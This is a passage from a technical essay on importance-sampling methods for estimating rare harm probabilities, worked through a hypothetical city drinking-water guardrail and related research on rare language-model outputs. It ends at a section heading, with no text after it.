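The sums run over the draws. The sampler now has to cover harmless hypotheses as well, because they count in the denominator. If the sampler never generated h1, the city would get an estimate of 14.8%, however many draws it took.

The error of this estimator is

estimate − μ = Σ v(h) × (harm(h) − μ) / Σ v(h)

With many draws, the denominator is close to n × c₀, so the error is close to the mean of w(h) × (harm(h) − μ). That quantity has an expected value of zero, so the variance of the estimate is approximately V / n, where

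V = Σ [P(h | D)² / q(h)] × (harm(h) − μ)²

V is the variance per sample. Since the denominator is also random, there is a small bias, approximately

−(1/n) × Σ [P(h | D)² / q(h)] × (harm(h) − μ)

The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias can matter with few draws but hardly matters with enough of them. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that reduces the bias, without increasing the variance, by repeatedly resampling from the same draws and weights.

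Different proposals give the following results for the city. The last column shows how many draws are needed for the 1% threshold to lie two standard errors below the correct value of 1.57%.

| Proposal | Variance per sample | Standard error with 100 draws | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.00887 | 0.94 points | 1,100 |
| Harm-weighted, β = 1 | 0.00325 | 0.57 points | 400 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.00078 | 0.28 points | 96 |
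| Best possible single proposal | 0.00075 | 0.27 points | 92 |

The harm-weighted proposal would have had zero variance with the exact posterior, but here it needs four times as many draws as the mixture because it rarely samples h1. h1 has 90% of the posterior, so it dominates the normalising sum, but it makes up only about 6% of harm-weighted draws and accounts for 93% of the variance.

With this proposal the weights are proportional to 1 / harm(h), so the estimator reduces to the harmonic mean of the harm probabilities in the sample:

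estimate = n / Σ [1 / harm(h)]

Each draw of h1 adds 1,000 to the denominator, while a draw of h3 adds 1.7. If h1 comes up three times in a hundred draws, the estimate is about 2.7%, and if it comes up nine times, the estimate is about 1.0%. Ten draws have a 55% chance of not including h1 at all, in which case the estimate is far too high. The estimate is therefore biased upward, by about 0.2 percentage points with a hundred draws.

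Luck also partly explains why harm-weighted draws beat posterior draws in the table. If h1 predicted a harm probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the harm-weighted sampler would almost never generate it. Its variance per sample would rise to 2.9, more than 300 times that of posterior draws, while the mixture's variance would stay at 0.00078.

The last row of the table is a lower bound for any self-normalised estimator that uses independent draws from one proposal. Tim Hesterberg showed in 1988 that the best such proposal is proportional to P(h | D) × |harm(h) − μ|, and that its variance per sample is the square of the average distance between harm(h) and μ. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues show in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference* (2020) that this variance is at most 4μ² for any non-negative function, such as a harm probability. With the best proposal, the standard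 error after n draws is therefore at most 2/√n times the harm probability, however rare the harm is.

The formula for this proposal includes μ, so the city can't train a sampler for it directly. It could use a running estimate of μ, but a poor early estimate would direct the sampler to the wrong hypotheses. *Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (Branchini and Elvira, 2025) approximates the optimal proposal in repeated rounds of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and points out that most adaptive methods overlook this proposal. For the city, the gain over an equal mixture would be about 4%.

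### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg recommended such mixtures in 1995 under the name defensive importance sampling. If half of the proposal is the posterior, q(h) is at least half of P(h | D), so no importance weight can exceed 2. The mixture also gives every hypothesis at least half the probability that either component gives it, so the variance V is at most twice that of the better component. For the city, this guarantees that V is below 0.0065. The actual V is much lower because the posterior draws supply h1 and the harm-weighted draws supply h3 and h4.

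To get this protection, the city has to compute every draw's weight from the mixture's probability, whichever sampler produced it. If the harm-weighted sampler generates h1, the weight is 1.9 using the mixture's probability, but 15.7 using the sampler's own. So each network must evaluate every sampled hypothesis, including those the other generated.

It also helps to take exactly fifty draws from each sampler instead of choosing the sampler by coin toss for each draw. Taking a fixed number from each sampler and weighting by the mixture is the most common form of multiple importance sampling, known as the balance heuristic. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (Goliński, Wood and Rainforth, 2019) estimated a small tail probability in five dimensions by sampling at random from an equal mixture, and with only two draws the relative squared error reached 10^18. Sometimes both draws came from the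 component that sampled the tail, which put the estimate close to 1, and taking one draw from each component would have prevented this.

With ordinary importance weights and a known posterior, mixing has a cost. The harm-weighted target alone has zero variance, and adding posterior draws raises this to about 0.0002 per sample. Art Owen and Yi Zhou found a remedy in 2000, which uses the proposals as control variates. A control variate is a quantity whose true average is known, so its error in the sample shows how unrepresentative the sample is. Let q₁ be the harm-weighted sampler and q the mixture. The probabilities in q₁ add up to 1, so the average of q₁(h) / q(h) over many draws from the mixture must be 1. The corrected estimate is

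β₁ + (1/n) × Σ [P(h | D) × harm(h) − β₁ × q₁(h)] / q(h)

where β₁ is a coefficient that the city fits to the draws by regression. If q₁ is exact and β₁ equals μ, every bracket is zero and the estimate is exact again. When the posterior has an unknown constant, the city can apply the same correction to the numerator and denominator separately.

According to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), this method limits how much the variance can exceed that of the best proposal in the mixture, even if nobody knows which proposal is best. This is useful for a guardrail with several samplers of uncertain quality. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applies the method to testing how automated vehicles handle overtaking, where the samples are traffic scenarios and the model of the world is fixed. A companion paper, *Adaptive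 Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), warns that the coefficients become hard to estimate when scenarios have many dimensions. Hypotheses written as text would probably have the same problem.

### A separate sampler for each sum

A mixture compromises between two jobs. The numerator of the self-normalised estimator needs harm-weighted draws and the denominator needs posterior draws. Target-aware Bayesian inference, the framework that Rainforth and colleagues introduced, gives each sum its own sampler and its own draws:

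estimate = [mean of u(h) × harm(h) / q₁(h), with h from q₁] / [mean of u(h) / q₀(h), with h from q₀]

Here q₁ is the harm-weighted sampler and q₀ is the posterior sampler. Each mean estimates a normalising constant. An ideal sampler needs only one draw to estimate its constant, so the error floor no longer applies. If the function could also be negative, the method would need a third sampler for the negative part.

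The city could also read this ratio from the learned constants of two flow networks, but when it estimates the ratio from draws, the weights correct for inaccurate proportions. Suppose the harm-weighted network generates h1 to h5 with probabilities of 15%, 15%, 50%, 18% and 2%, and the posterior network generates them with probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4%, 0.8% and 0.2%. Both sets of probabilities are noticeably wrong. With half the draws from each network, the variance per draw is 0.00018. An equal mixture of the same two networks has a variance of 0.00091, so it needs about five times as many draws for the same precision.

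Rainforth and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of draws among the samplers. Each sampler's share should be proportional to the relative standard deviation of its estimate, so here about 68% of the draws should be harm-weighted. An equal split is still a reasonable default, because this allocation lowers the variance only from 0.00018 to 0.00015.

Their main experiment used bell-shaped distributions in 10, 25 and 50 dimensions. The function was the probability density of a further data point, which they placed at increasing distances from the posterior. They compared separate samplers with single samplers that targeted either the posterior or the function-weighted posterior. Each sampler adapted to its earlier draws, and every method had ten million draws. The table shows typical relative errors, converted from the paper's average log errors.

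| Dimensions | Distance | Separate samplers | Posterior sampler | Function-weighted sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Small | 0.0015% | 0.16% | 6% |
| 50 | Small | 3.2% | 2.5% | 37% |
| 10 | Large | 0.0025% | 45% | 1,400% |
| 50 | Large | 2.8% | 72% | 5,800% |

Distance hardly affected the separate samplers, but the posterior sampler was close to useless at the largest distance. In 50 dimensions at a small distance, the separate samplers had no advantage. The function-weighted sampler did worst in every case, for the same reason that harm-weighted draws give a poor normalising sum for the city.

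In this experiment the sampler family could match both targets exactly. The paper proves that in that case the squared error can fall almost as fast as 1/n², compared with 1/n for standard methods, because the samplers improve as draws accumulate. On a curved two-dimensional distribution that the samplers could only approximate, the error fell at the standard 1/n rate. Separate samplers still had errors many orders of magnitude smaller than the single adaptive samplers did, but they didn't beat the floor for self-normalised estimators. Hypotheses about drinking water are surely more like this second case.

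The framework also works with any other method that estimates normalising constants. Rainforth and colleagues used it with annealed importance sampling, which moves draws from the prior to the target through a long series of intermediate distributions. They tested it on a 500-dimensional problem where the correct value was about 3.4 × 10^(−88). The version with separate targets gave accurate estimates, while the best of ten standard runs gave about 10^(−107). When the average harm probability is tiny, a standard run can wrongly return almost zero, and a guardrail would then treat the action as safe.

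### When sharing draws works better

Using separate samplers loses one advantage of the self-normalised estimator. Suppose every hypothesis predicted a 50% probability of harm. With a shared sample, one draw would give the right answer because its weight cancels. If the samples were separate, the two sums would have independent errors, and the ratio would be wrong unless both samplers were perfect. Rainforth and colleagues find that their method gains most when the posterior and the function-weighted posterior differ a lot, and that it can do worse when they are similar. For rare catastrophes, they usually differ a lot, since most of the posterior predicts almost no harm.

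Branchini and Elvira (2024), in *Generalizing Self-Normalized Importance Sampling with Couplings*, try to keep both advantages. They split the variance of the estimate into three terms. The first measures how badly the sampler fits the numerator, the second measures how badly it fits the denominator, and the third subtracts the errors the two sums share. Using a single sample for both sums makes it hard to reduce the first two terms together, and using independent samples gives up the reduction from the third. Their method draws hypotheses in pairs, one from each sampler, so that a large weight in the numerator tends to come with a large weight in the denominator. In some cases this makes an infinite variance finite. The method assumes that each sample is a list of real numbers, so it would not apply directly to hypotheses in text.

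*Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) divides the problem differently. At the correct μ, the hypotheses that predict more harm than average must exactly balance those that predict less:

Σ P(h | D) × max(harm(h) − μ, 0) = Σ P(h | D) × max(μ − harm(h), 0)

Each side has its own sampler, and the estimate is the μ at which the two weighted totals are equal. The unknown constant c₀ multiplies both sides, so it cancels and needs no estimate. For the city, an ideal sampler for the upper side would generate h3 in 86% of draws, and one for the lower side would generate h1 in 97%. Ideal samplers again give zero variance, but they depend on μ, so they are harder to train than a posterior sampler and a harm-weighted one.

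### Amortized versions

Goliński and colleagues trained networks that produce both proposals for any new data set. Their training differs from that of a flow network because it uses simulated examples. The city would draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate a pilot trial under it and train the network to recover the hypothesis from the trial's results. For the harm-weighted network, the loss on each example is

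−harm(h) × log q₁(h | D)

so a harmful hypothesis counts for more. If harmful hypotheses are rare in the prior, the city can draw the training examples from the prior multiplied by harm instead. This doesn't require the network to find a hypothesis before learning from it, but it does require a prior that someone can sample from and a simulator for every hypothesis in it. Most simulated trials would also look quite unlike the real one.

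Goliński and colleagues tested the method on the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a limit, given one noisy observation of it. In one dimension, the separate samplers had errors below the floor for self-normalised estimators. The equal mixture came very close to that floor, as it does in the city example, but needed about a thousand times as many draws as the separate samplers to reach the same relative error. A posterior sampler often drew no samples beyond the limit and so estimated the probability as zero. In five dimensions, the separate samplers still did better than the mixture, but by less, and their errors were no longer below the floor.

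A more realistic test used a simulator that predicted how a tumour would develop over a hundred days. The task was to estimate the expected loss from treating the patient, given two noisy measurements of the tumour's size. With two draws from each network, the separate samplers were as accurate as about 10,000 draws from the posterior network alone. The mixture again came close to the floor but was somewhat less accurate than the separate samplers. In all of these tests, a network trained only on the function-weighted target did far worse than the posterior network.

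The equal mixture looks like a sensible starting point for a guardrail. It does nearly as well as any single proposal can, limits the weights and uses the same networks as the separate method. The city could calculate both estimates from the same fifty draws per network. A large difference between them would be a reason to take more draws before deciding.

### What to record about each draw

All of this depends on knowing q(h), the probability that the sampler actually had of generating each hypothesis. A network that writes a hypothesis one piece at a time can supply q(h), but the recorded value must reflect the settings in use. If the city lowers the network's temperature to get more coherent text, or adds random steps to encourage exploration, the probabilities change. Restricting each step to the most likely options sets some probabilities to zero, which may make it impossible to sample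 h4.

Discarding bad drafts is a less obvious source of error. Suppose half of the posterior sampler's drafts are nonsense, and the software replaces them without recording them. Each acceptable hypothesis is then drawn with twice its recorded probability, so the estimated denominator doubles. With separate samplers for the numerator and denominator, the city's estimate falls from 1.57% to 0.78%, and the guardrail approves the inhibitor. A self-normalised estimate from a single sampler would be unaffected, because the same factor appears in both sums. The simplest fix is to count each discarded draft as a draw with zero weight.

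Sampling from the prior makes the proposal probabilities unnecessary. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) is closer to hypothesis search than the other work in this section, because its samples are candidate statistical models that a language model writes from a description of the problem. The distribution that generates them also serves as the prior, so it cancels in u(h) / q(h), and each weight is just the likelihood. However, the variance can grow with the chi-squared divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how far the data have moved the probabilities. If the data raised one hypothesis's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the paper's upper limit on the variance would be at least 250 times the limit for posterior draws.

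For some hypotheses, we don't know how likely they were to be proposed. A chemist who suggests h3 can't say how likely she was to think of it, and the probability that a local search finds a particular hypothesis is usually unknown too. The city can put such hypotheses on a fixed list, add their exact values of u(h) and u(h) × harm(h) to the two sums, and use random draws only for everything else. When a sampler generates a hypothesis already on the list, that draw gets zero weight so that the hypothesis isn't counted twice.

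The importance weights are correct only if duplicates among the random draws are kept. A hundred draws from the equal mixture will include h1 about 48 times and h3 about 39 times. If the software keeps one copy of each hypothesis but still applies the weights, the estimate comes out at about 2.4%. It would be consistent to drop the weights too and add up u(h) and u(h) × harm(h) over the distinct hypotheses. That works for five hypotheses, but in a large space it leaves out every hypothesis that wasn't sampled.

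Two texts can also express the same hypothesis. If the sampler can write h3 in twenty equally likely ways, it produces each wording with a twentieth of its total probability of producing h3. Dividing the full prior of h3 by the probability of one wording therefore makes the weight twenty times too large. The city should either divide the prior among the wordings or add up the sampler's probabilities for all the wordings.

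The many paths of a flow network cause a similar problem. Using only the probability of the path that the network happened to follow inflates the weight of h3. It would inflate the weights of long harmless hypotheses in the same way, so the final estimate could be wrong in either direction. The backward policy from training provides a correction. The weight of a draw that followed path τ becomes

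u(h) × P_B(τ | h) / P_F(τ)

In the expected value, P_F cancels and the backward probabilities for each hypothesis add up to 1, which leaves the sum of u(h), as required. This holds if the forward policy gives nonzero probability to every path that the backward policy does. For the harm-weighted network, the numerator also includes harm(h). The city therefore needs to store the whole path. For a mixture of two networks, it also needs the path's probability under both and a shared backward policy.

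Partial hypotheses need one more entry in the record. Their likelihood is itself an estimate, based on randomly filled-in details, and the noise adds to the variance. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) derives the effect: if s(h) is the standard deviation of the noise in u(h), then u(h)² + s(h)² replaces u(h)² in the formula for the variance. The best single proposal is then proportional to

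√(u(h)² + s(h)²) × |harm(h) − μ|

A story whose noise is twice its value should get about 2.2 times as many draws as an otherwise identical story without noise. To measure that noise, the city has to keep the separate likelihood estimates for each set of details as well as their average.

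## Detecting estimates that are silently too low

Suppose the city uses the equal mixture of two networks, and neither network ever writes h3. The self-normalised estimate settles at 0.38%, and the guardrail approves the inhibitor. An engineer who checks the quality of the draws will find nothing wrong. The usual measures even look better than they would if the networks covered every hypothesis.

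| With 100 draws | Networks cover all five hypotheses | Networks miss h3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value the estimate settles at | 1.57% | 0.38% |
| Standard error | 0.28 points | 0.05 points |
| Effective sample size | 56 | 67 |
| Largest weight, relative to the average weight | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The 1% threshold is almost twelve standard errors above 0.38%, so the engineer would report the result with great confidence. But the standard error only measures how much the estimate would change if the city reran the same networks, which would miss h3 again. The effective sample size rises because the harm-weighted network, without h3, draws h1 and h2 more often, which brings its output closer to the posterior and makes the weights more even.

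### What the standard diagnostics measure

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Xu's test with eight clusters showed that it can be almost perfect even when the samples miss most of the target.

The Pareto-k diagnostic extrapolates slightly beyond the sample. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, 20 out of 100 draws or 300 out of 10,000. The curve's shape parameter, k, describes how heavy the tail of the weights is. If k is below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance. If k is above 0.7, the estimate converges too slowly to be useful, and the software should warn the user. The method works when the weights already drawn rise gradually towards the larger ones not yet drawn. In the city's sample, no weight is more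 than 1.6 times the average, so there is no tail to extrapolate.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, give an example of the same failure. The target is two well-separated bell curves, one with 80% of the probability and one with 20%, and the approximation settles on one of them. Every importance weight is then the same, so k is 0, a perfect score. They add that in practice a missing peak often distorts the rest of the approximation enough to raise k. On a leukaemia data set with 7,129 variables and 72 observations, their approximation missed one of two peaks for some parameters, and k was 9.8. A high k is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a low k is only weak evidence that the estimate is sound.

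A sampler that almost never writes h3 behaves much the same way. Suppose it writes h3 once in a million draws, and the city takes 10,000 draws with ordinary importance weights. In 99 runs out of 100, h3 does not come up and the estimate is about 0.37%. In the other run, h3 comes up once, with a weight of 20,000, and the estimate is about 120%. These results average to the correct 1.57%, so the estimator is unbiased, but a city that runs it once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

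### How many draws would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work out how many draws it takes to avoid this. For an estimate of the average harm probability, the relevant target T is the harm-weighted one with β = 1. If q is the proposal, the required number of draws is roughly

n ≈ e^L, where L = Σ T(h) × log [T(h) / q(h)]

L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and proposal. Adding 1 to L multiplies the required number of draws by about 2.7, and an L of 30 requires about ten trillion. For a city that samples from the exact posterior, L is 3.1 and e^L is 23. With 23 draws, the city has a 40% chance of seeing h3 or h4 at least once. The important hypotheses therefore begin to appear at around e^L draws, but deciding with confidence takes many more.

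In one example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the sampler tosses a fair coin 100 times and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The formula gives about 3,700 as the number of draws needed, give or take a factor of about fifty, while a calculation from the variance gives 2.8 million. They argue that the variance calculation often gives far more draws than accurate estimation needs. When they ran the example with up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even where the actual error was large.

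The short formula is reliable when the logarithm of T(h) / q(h) is close to its average for most hypotheses drawn from the target. A nearly missed mode violates this condition. If the harm-weighted network generates h3 once in a million draws and generates all other hypotheses in the right proportions, e^L is about 23,000, but h3 takes a million draws on average to appear. The full theorem accounts for this with an extra term, whose importance *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also stresses. With that term, the city needs about 26 million draws to guarantee an average relative error below 17%.

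The variance gives a better warning here because it leads to a figure of about 590,000. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance depends on the squares of the weights, so a rare, very large weight dominates it, while the divergence averages their logarithms, which reduces the effect of such weights. The gap between the two figures can be arbitrarily large. Both figures are infinite if the network gives h3 no probability.

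Both calculations require T(h3), which the city doesn't have. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from several other measures of distance, but these also require some knowledge of the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge the problem and look for a test that uses only the draws. They prove that the estimated variance can't be that test, because for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the variance will probably have passed, however bad the sampler is. The sample size they can prove is very large (about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem shows that the test fails in principle, but we can infer little from it about ordinary runs.

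They suggest measuring the largest single weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, and treating the sample as large enough if that share is below a threshold such as 1%. This worked on the coins, but they also describe a case where it fails. A sampler picks among a million boxes with equal probability, while the target puts half its weight on one box and spreads the rest evenly. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss that box. All the weights are then equal, the largest is 0.1% of the total, and the estimate is half what it should be. The city's sampler without h3 would pass the same test after 200 draws.

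### More than one route to harm

Engineers who simulate rare failures had encountered this problem by the 1990s. A common importance sampling technique uses large deviations theory to find the most likely way for the failure to happen, then concentrates sampling there. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) constructs cases in which this technique does worse than plain simulation, because its variance shrinks more slowly as the event becomes rarer.

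*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang et al., 2020) analyses a simple case of this kind. Suppose a quantity follows a standard bell curve and causes harm above 4 or below −4. Each tail has a probability of about 0.0032%, so the probability of harm is about 0.0063%. A sampler centred on 4 reaches the upper tail in half its draws, but reaches the lower tail less than once in 10^15. After 10,000 draws, the estimate is about 0.0032%, half the true value, with an apparent error of about 2% of the estimate. The true variance per draw is more than four million, compared with 0.00006 for plain simulation. Nearly all of it comes from draws in the lower tail, which each have a weight in the billions but are too rare to appear in practice.

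Arief and colleagues prove that the true relative error grows exponentially as the harmful values move further out, while the error the user observes very probably grows much more slowly. Giving each route to harm its own part of the proposal distribution fixes this. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, used such mixtures to address the 1997 counterexamples. The routes are easy to list for a bell curve, but the city is searching because it doesn't know that old pipes are one of its routes.

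### Approaching the event in stages

Staged methods look for the routes to harm as they go, starting with a milder event and gradually making it more severe. The cross-entropy method does this by adjusting the sampler. It draws a batch, fits a new sampler to the draws that come closest to harm, and repeats with a stricter standard until harm is common among the draws. How much it can find depends on which distributions the sampler can represent. A single bell curve, for example, will usually concentrate on one region and miss the others.

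Like sequential Monte Carlo, subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting work with a population of samples, but they also vary the copied samples and raise the threshold for survival at each stage. The product of the fractions that survive each stage estimates the probability of the final event.

Suppose the city wants the posterior weight of hypotheses under which some resident receives ten times the safe dose of a poison. If we leave out h5 and invent the doses, the posterior weights above each dose level might be as follows.

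| Highest dose any resident receives | Harmless breakdown | Lead | Summer toxin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a tenth of the safe dose | 7.8% | 2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Above the safe dose | 0% | 1.32% | 0.18% | 1.5% |
| Above ten times the safe dose | 0% | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0.3% |

The run starts with 200 draws from the posterior, and about 20 of them are above the first level. The method copies these until it has 200 again and makes random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes it back below the level. About 30 of the 200 are now above the second level. After another round of copying and changing, about 40 are above the third. The estimate is

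(20 / 200) × (30 / 200) × (40 / 200) = 0.3%

which is correct. Three batches of 200 direct draws would have contained fewer than two such hypotheses on average.

However, there is a 67% chance (0.998^200) that the first 200 draws include no summer-toxin hypothesis. Small changes to a hypothesis about lead will hardly ever turn it into one about August heat, so a run that starts without the toxin won't find it later. The surviving fractions are then about 9.8%, 13.5% and 9.1%, none of which looks odd, and the estimate is 0.12%. The method is unbiased when the levels are fixed in advance, so the other third of the runs must average about 0.67% to make up for this. Starting with 2,000 draws would cut the chance of missing the toxin to about 2%, so most of the city's extra effort should go into the first stage.

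A larger population doesn't help if the levels are badly chosen. Suppose the city ranked hypotheses by the dose in an average week. The toxin forms only in the hottest weeks, so the toxin hypothesis would score close to zero, and every run would discard it at the first level. Before using a staged method, the city has to check whether every serious danger would look at least a little worrying at each stage, but it can do this only for dangers it has thought of.

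### Replacing the estimate with an upper bound

Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep-PrAE, aims for an estimate of the probability that is not too low, rather than an exact one. First, a staged method or some other sampler chooses scenarios to test, and a simulator labels each one safe or dangerous. Deep-PrAE then counts every scenario as dangerous unless the tests show that it must be safe.

This assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a scenario is dangerous, so is any other that is at least as extreme in every respect. One safe test therefore clears all scenarios that are milder in every respect. The region not yet cleared is certain to contain every dangerous scenario. Its boundary is jagged, so the method trains a neural network to learn a smoother one, then moves that boundary outwards until it encloses every uncleared scenario. In the second stage, an optimiser finds the most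 probable point in each part of the enlarged region, and importance sampling uses one bell curve centred on each of these points. The result is an upper bound, apart from a small sampling error.

The first test had two dimensions and two dangerous regions, with failure probabilities as low as about 10^(−24). Each method had 30,000 simulations. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region and gave an estimate about 50% too low, yet its apparent relative error was under 5% in nearly every case. Adaptive multilevel splitting was 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but the experimenters knew that two was the right number. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always contained the correct value, even though its first stage used the samples from the single bell curve. Without the neural network, the bounds were still valid, but the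 upper one was up to a hundred times looser.

In the second test, an automated car followed another car for 60 seconds, and the lead driver's behaviour changed randomly every four seconds. Plain simulation found no crashes in 10,000 runs. The single bell curve and multilevel splitting both gave stable estimates, but these were probably too low, because other methods with no guarantee against underestimation gave higher ones. This test is weaker evidence because the true crash probability is unknown. Deep-PrAE needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the probability was below one in 100 million, while plain simulation would need an estimated 3.7 months.

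*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to distributions other than the bell curve, but it still relies on monotonicity. Some details within h3 meet that condition. If 5,000 lead pipes in slightly acidic water are safe, then 3,000 pipes in less acidic water should be safe too, and the city could use this to bound the harm from lead. Chemical mechanisms have no such ordering. Proving that the inhibitor doesn't attack lead doesn't show that it is safe in August, so a bound on h3 would not reveal that h4 was missing.

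### Rare outputs of language models

Experiments with language models are closer to hypothesis search because their samples are text. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate the probability that a model produces a particular rare output when its inputs come from a known distribution. Wu and Hilton used eight types of text to test two kinds of importance sampling over inputs against methods that extrapolate from ordinary samples. In one set of results, the two importance samplers had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 for the best extrapolation and 6.5 for a constant guess. In another, both samplers scored about 3.2, compared with 4.9 for the best extrapolation and 6.9 for a constant guess.

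Directed sampling was better on average, but neither of the two importance samplers was reliably better than the other. On text about camels, in the first set, the first scored 1.5 and the second 4.3. On hexadecimal text, the first scored 3.7 and the second 2.2. On text in capital letters, one of them scored 6.6, well behind the best extrapolation at 4.1. A city would therefore learn something from running two different search methods, since a hypothesis that is hard for one to find may be easy for the other.

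Later work uses more of the tools described above. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies staged sampling to a model's internal activations, because text doesn't change in small continuous steps and so the method is hard to use on it directly. The paper also warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability, and that results may not transfer from one search method to another.

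*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method closer to a harm-weighted sampler. The method steers a language model towards harmful answers, then uses the steered model as the proposal distribution for estimating how often the original model gives such answers. The paper also discusses a related method that runs Markov chain Monte Carlo on a model's outputs, reweighted by a judge's score. This is effectively a harm-weighted target, although the experiments measured the readability of simple stories.

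In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour that never appeared in testing. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a certain output. They then fitted a curve to only the highest of these probabilities and extended it to the much larger number of queries expected after release. Forecasts made this way were effective in all the settings they tried. Fitting one log-normal curve to all the queries instead made the extreme probabilities moderately too low, which made the predicted frequency of dangerous queries far too low.

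This is encouraging for rare cases that are extreme versions of common ones. It is less encouraging for a missed mode, because lead in old pipes is not an extreme version of a stable inhibitor, and the harm probabilities of h1 and h2 give no information about the lead. The researchers in all of these studies could also sample directly from the distribution they cared about, given enough time, whereas the city has only a network's approximation of its posterior.

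### Planting hypotheses that the sampler should find

The simplest way to test a search is to hide something and check whether the search finds it. Yao and colleagues describe a formal version for approximate posteriors. They draw a "true" value from the prior, simulate data from it, fit the approximation to those data, and check where the true value falls within the approximation. A systematic pattern over many repetitions shows that the approximation is biased. Because the true values come from the prior rather than the approximation, the test can reveal modes that the approximation misses.

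However, the test measures average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the leukaemia example, it detected no bias for one coefficient, even though the approximation badly underestimated that coefficient on the real data.

Most hypotheses drawn at random from the city's prior would be harmless, so its engineers should choose harmful ones. They could take sixty known ways a chemical has contaminated drinking water, simulate a pilot trial under each, and run the sampler on the results. If it finds all sixty, they can be 95% confident that it would find at least 95% of hypotheses of the same kind. To check an estimate, they should also compare how often the sampler generates each hypothesis with how often it should. In the real case, for example, h3 should come up 6.3 times as often as h4.

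The words "of the same kind" matter because known cases come from textbooks, and a network trained on those textbooks may have memorised them without being good at finding new ones. A stricter test would be to train a second network on data with every mention of lead removed, then check whether it could work out the danger from what remained. Success would be evidence that the network can find dangers like h4, which nobody has written down. This test still assumes that the harm scorer recognises the danger once the sampler has found it.

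When someone suggests a particular hypothesis, its reward provides a quick check on the learned constant Z. Z should be the total reward, so no single reward should exceed it. If the harm-weighted network has learned a Z of 0.37% and a chemist proposes h3, whose reward on the same scale is 1.2%, then the learned Z is certainly too low.

### Starting the search again

Yao and colleagues also suggest looking for separate modes by starting the approximation several times from widely scattered points. If each new search has a 30% chance of finding h3, ten independent searches will all miss it only 3% of the time. The city should pool everything the searches find and recalculate the estimate. Averaging the separate estimates, or throwing out the highest as an outlier, would weaken or discard the result that included h3.

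Comparing the searches also gives a rough estimate of how many harmful hypotheses are still missing. Suppose one search finds 40, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second search found half of the first search's hypotheses, which suggests that its 50 are about half of all the harmful ones. That would make about 100 in total, of which 30 are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if some hypotheses are easy for both searches to find and others are hard for both, and this is likely.

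Restarting a network with new random numbers adds little independence if the training data, prior and vocabulary stay the same. Ten copies whose training data contains nothing about pipes will all give the same estimate of 0.38%. It would be better to change the starting hypotheses, the search method or the underlying language model, and to get one of the lists from chemists who haven't seen the others. Agreement among searches that differ this much is fairly good evidence that no easily found danger is missing.

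### Bounding the constant from both sides

A more exact test uses a lower and an upper bound on the normalising constant, like those for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Let R(h) be the reward and q(h) the network's probability, and take the logarithm of R(h) / q(h) for each hypothesis. Its average over the network's own draws is at most log Z. Its average over exact draws from the target is at least log Z. The distance between the two averages is

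D(q, T) + D(T, q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken once in each direction. It is zero only if the network matches the target exactly.

Suppose again that the network writes h3 once in a million draws. Its own draws give a lower bound of 0.37% for Z, with almost no variation, so nothing looks wrong. But even a single exact draw from the target has a 77% chance of being h3 and exposing the enormous mismatch between the network and the target. The upper bound from exact draws is about 355, although Z can't exceed 1.

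The city can't obtain exact draws for its real trial, but it can create simulated trials that come with one. It draws a hypothesis from the prior, keeps it with a probability equal to harm(h), and simulates the trial under any hypothesis it keeps. The chance of getting a particular hypothesis together with particular results is then proportional to

P(h) × harm(h) × P(D | h)

which is the reward. Given the simulated results, the hypothesis is therefore an exact draw from the harm-weighted target, even though nobody has calculated that target. Repeating this over a few hundred simulated trials would show how often the network has a serious gap and which hypotheses fall into it.

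If the bounds stay close together, the network covers the dangers that the city's own prior and simulator can produce. A prior that gives almost no weight to reactions with pipe metals will almost never generate a simulated trial about lead, so the network could pass without being tested on lead. The simulated trials should also resemble the real one. A network that does well when every trial includes a summer and some old pipes may still fail on data from one winter in a new district, because the search then has to come up with the dangers of summer and old pipes without any hint of them in the results.

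## When the generator exploits the harm scorer or drops plausibility

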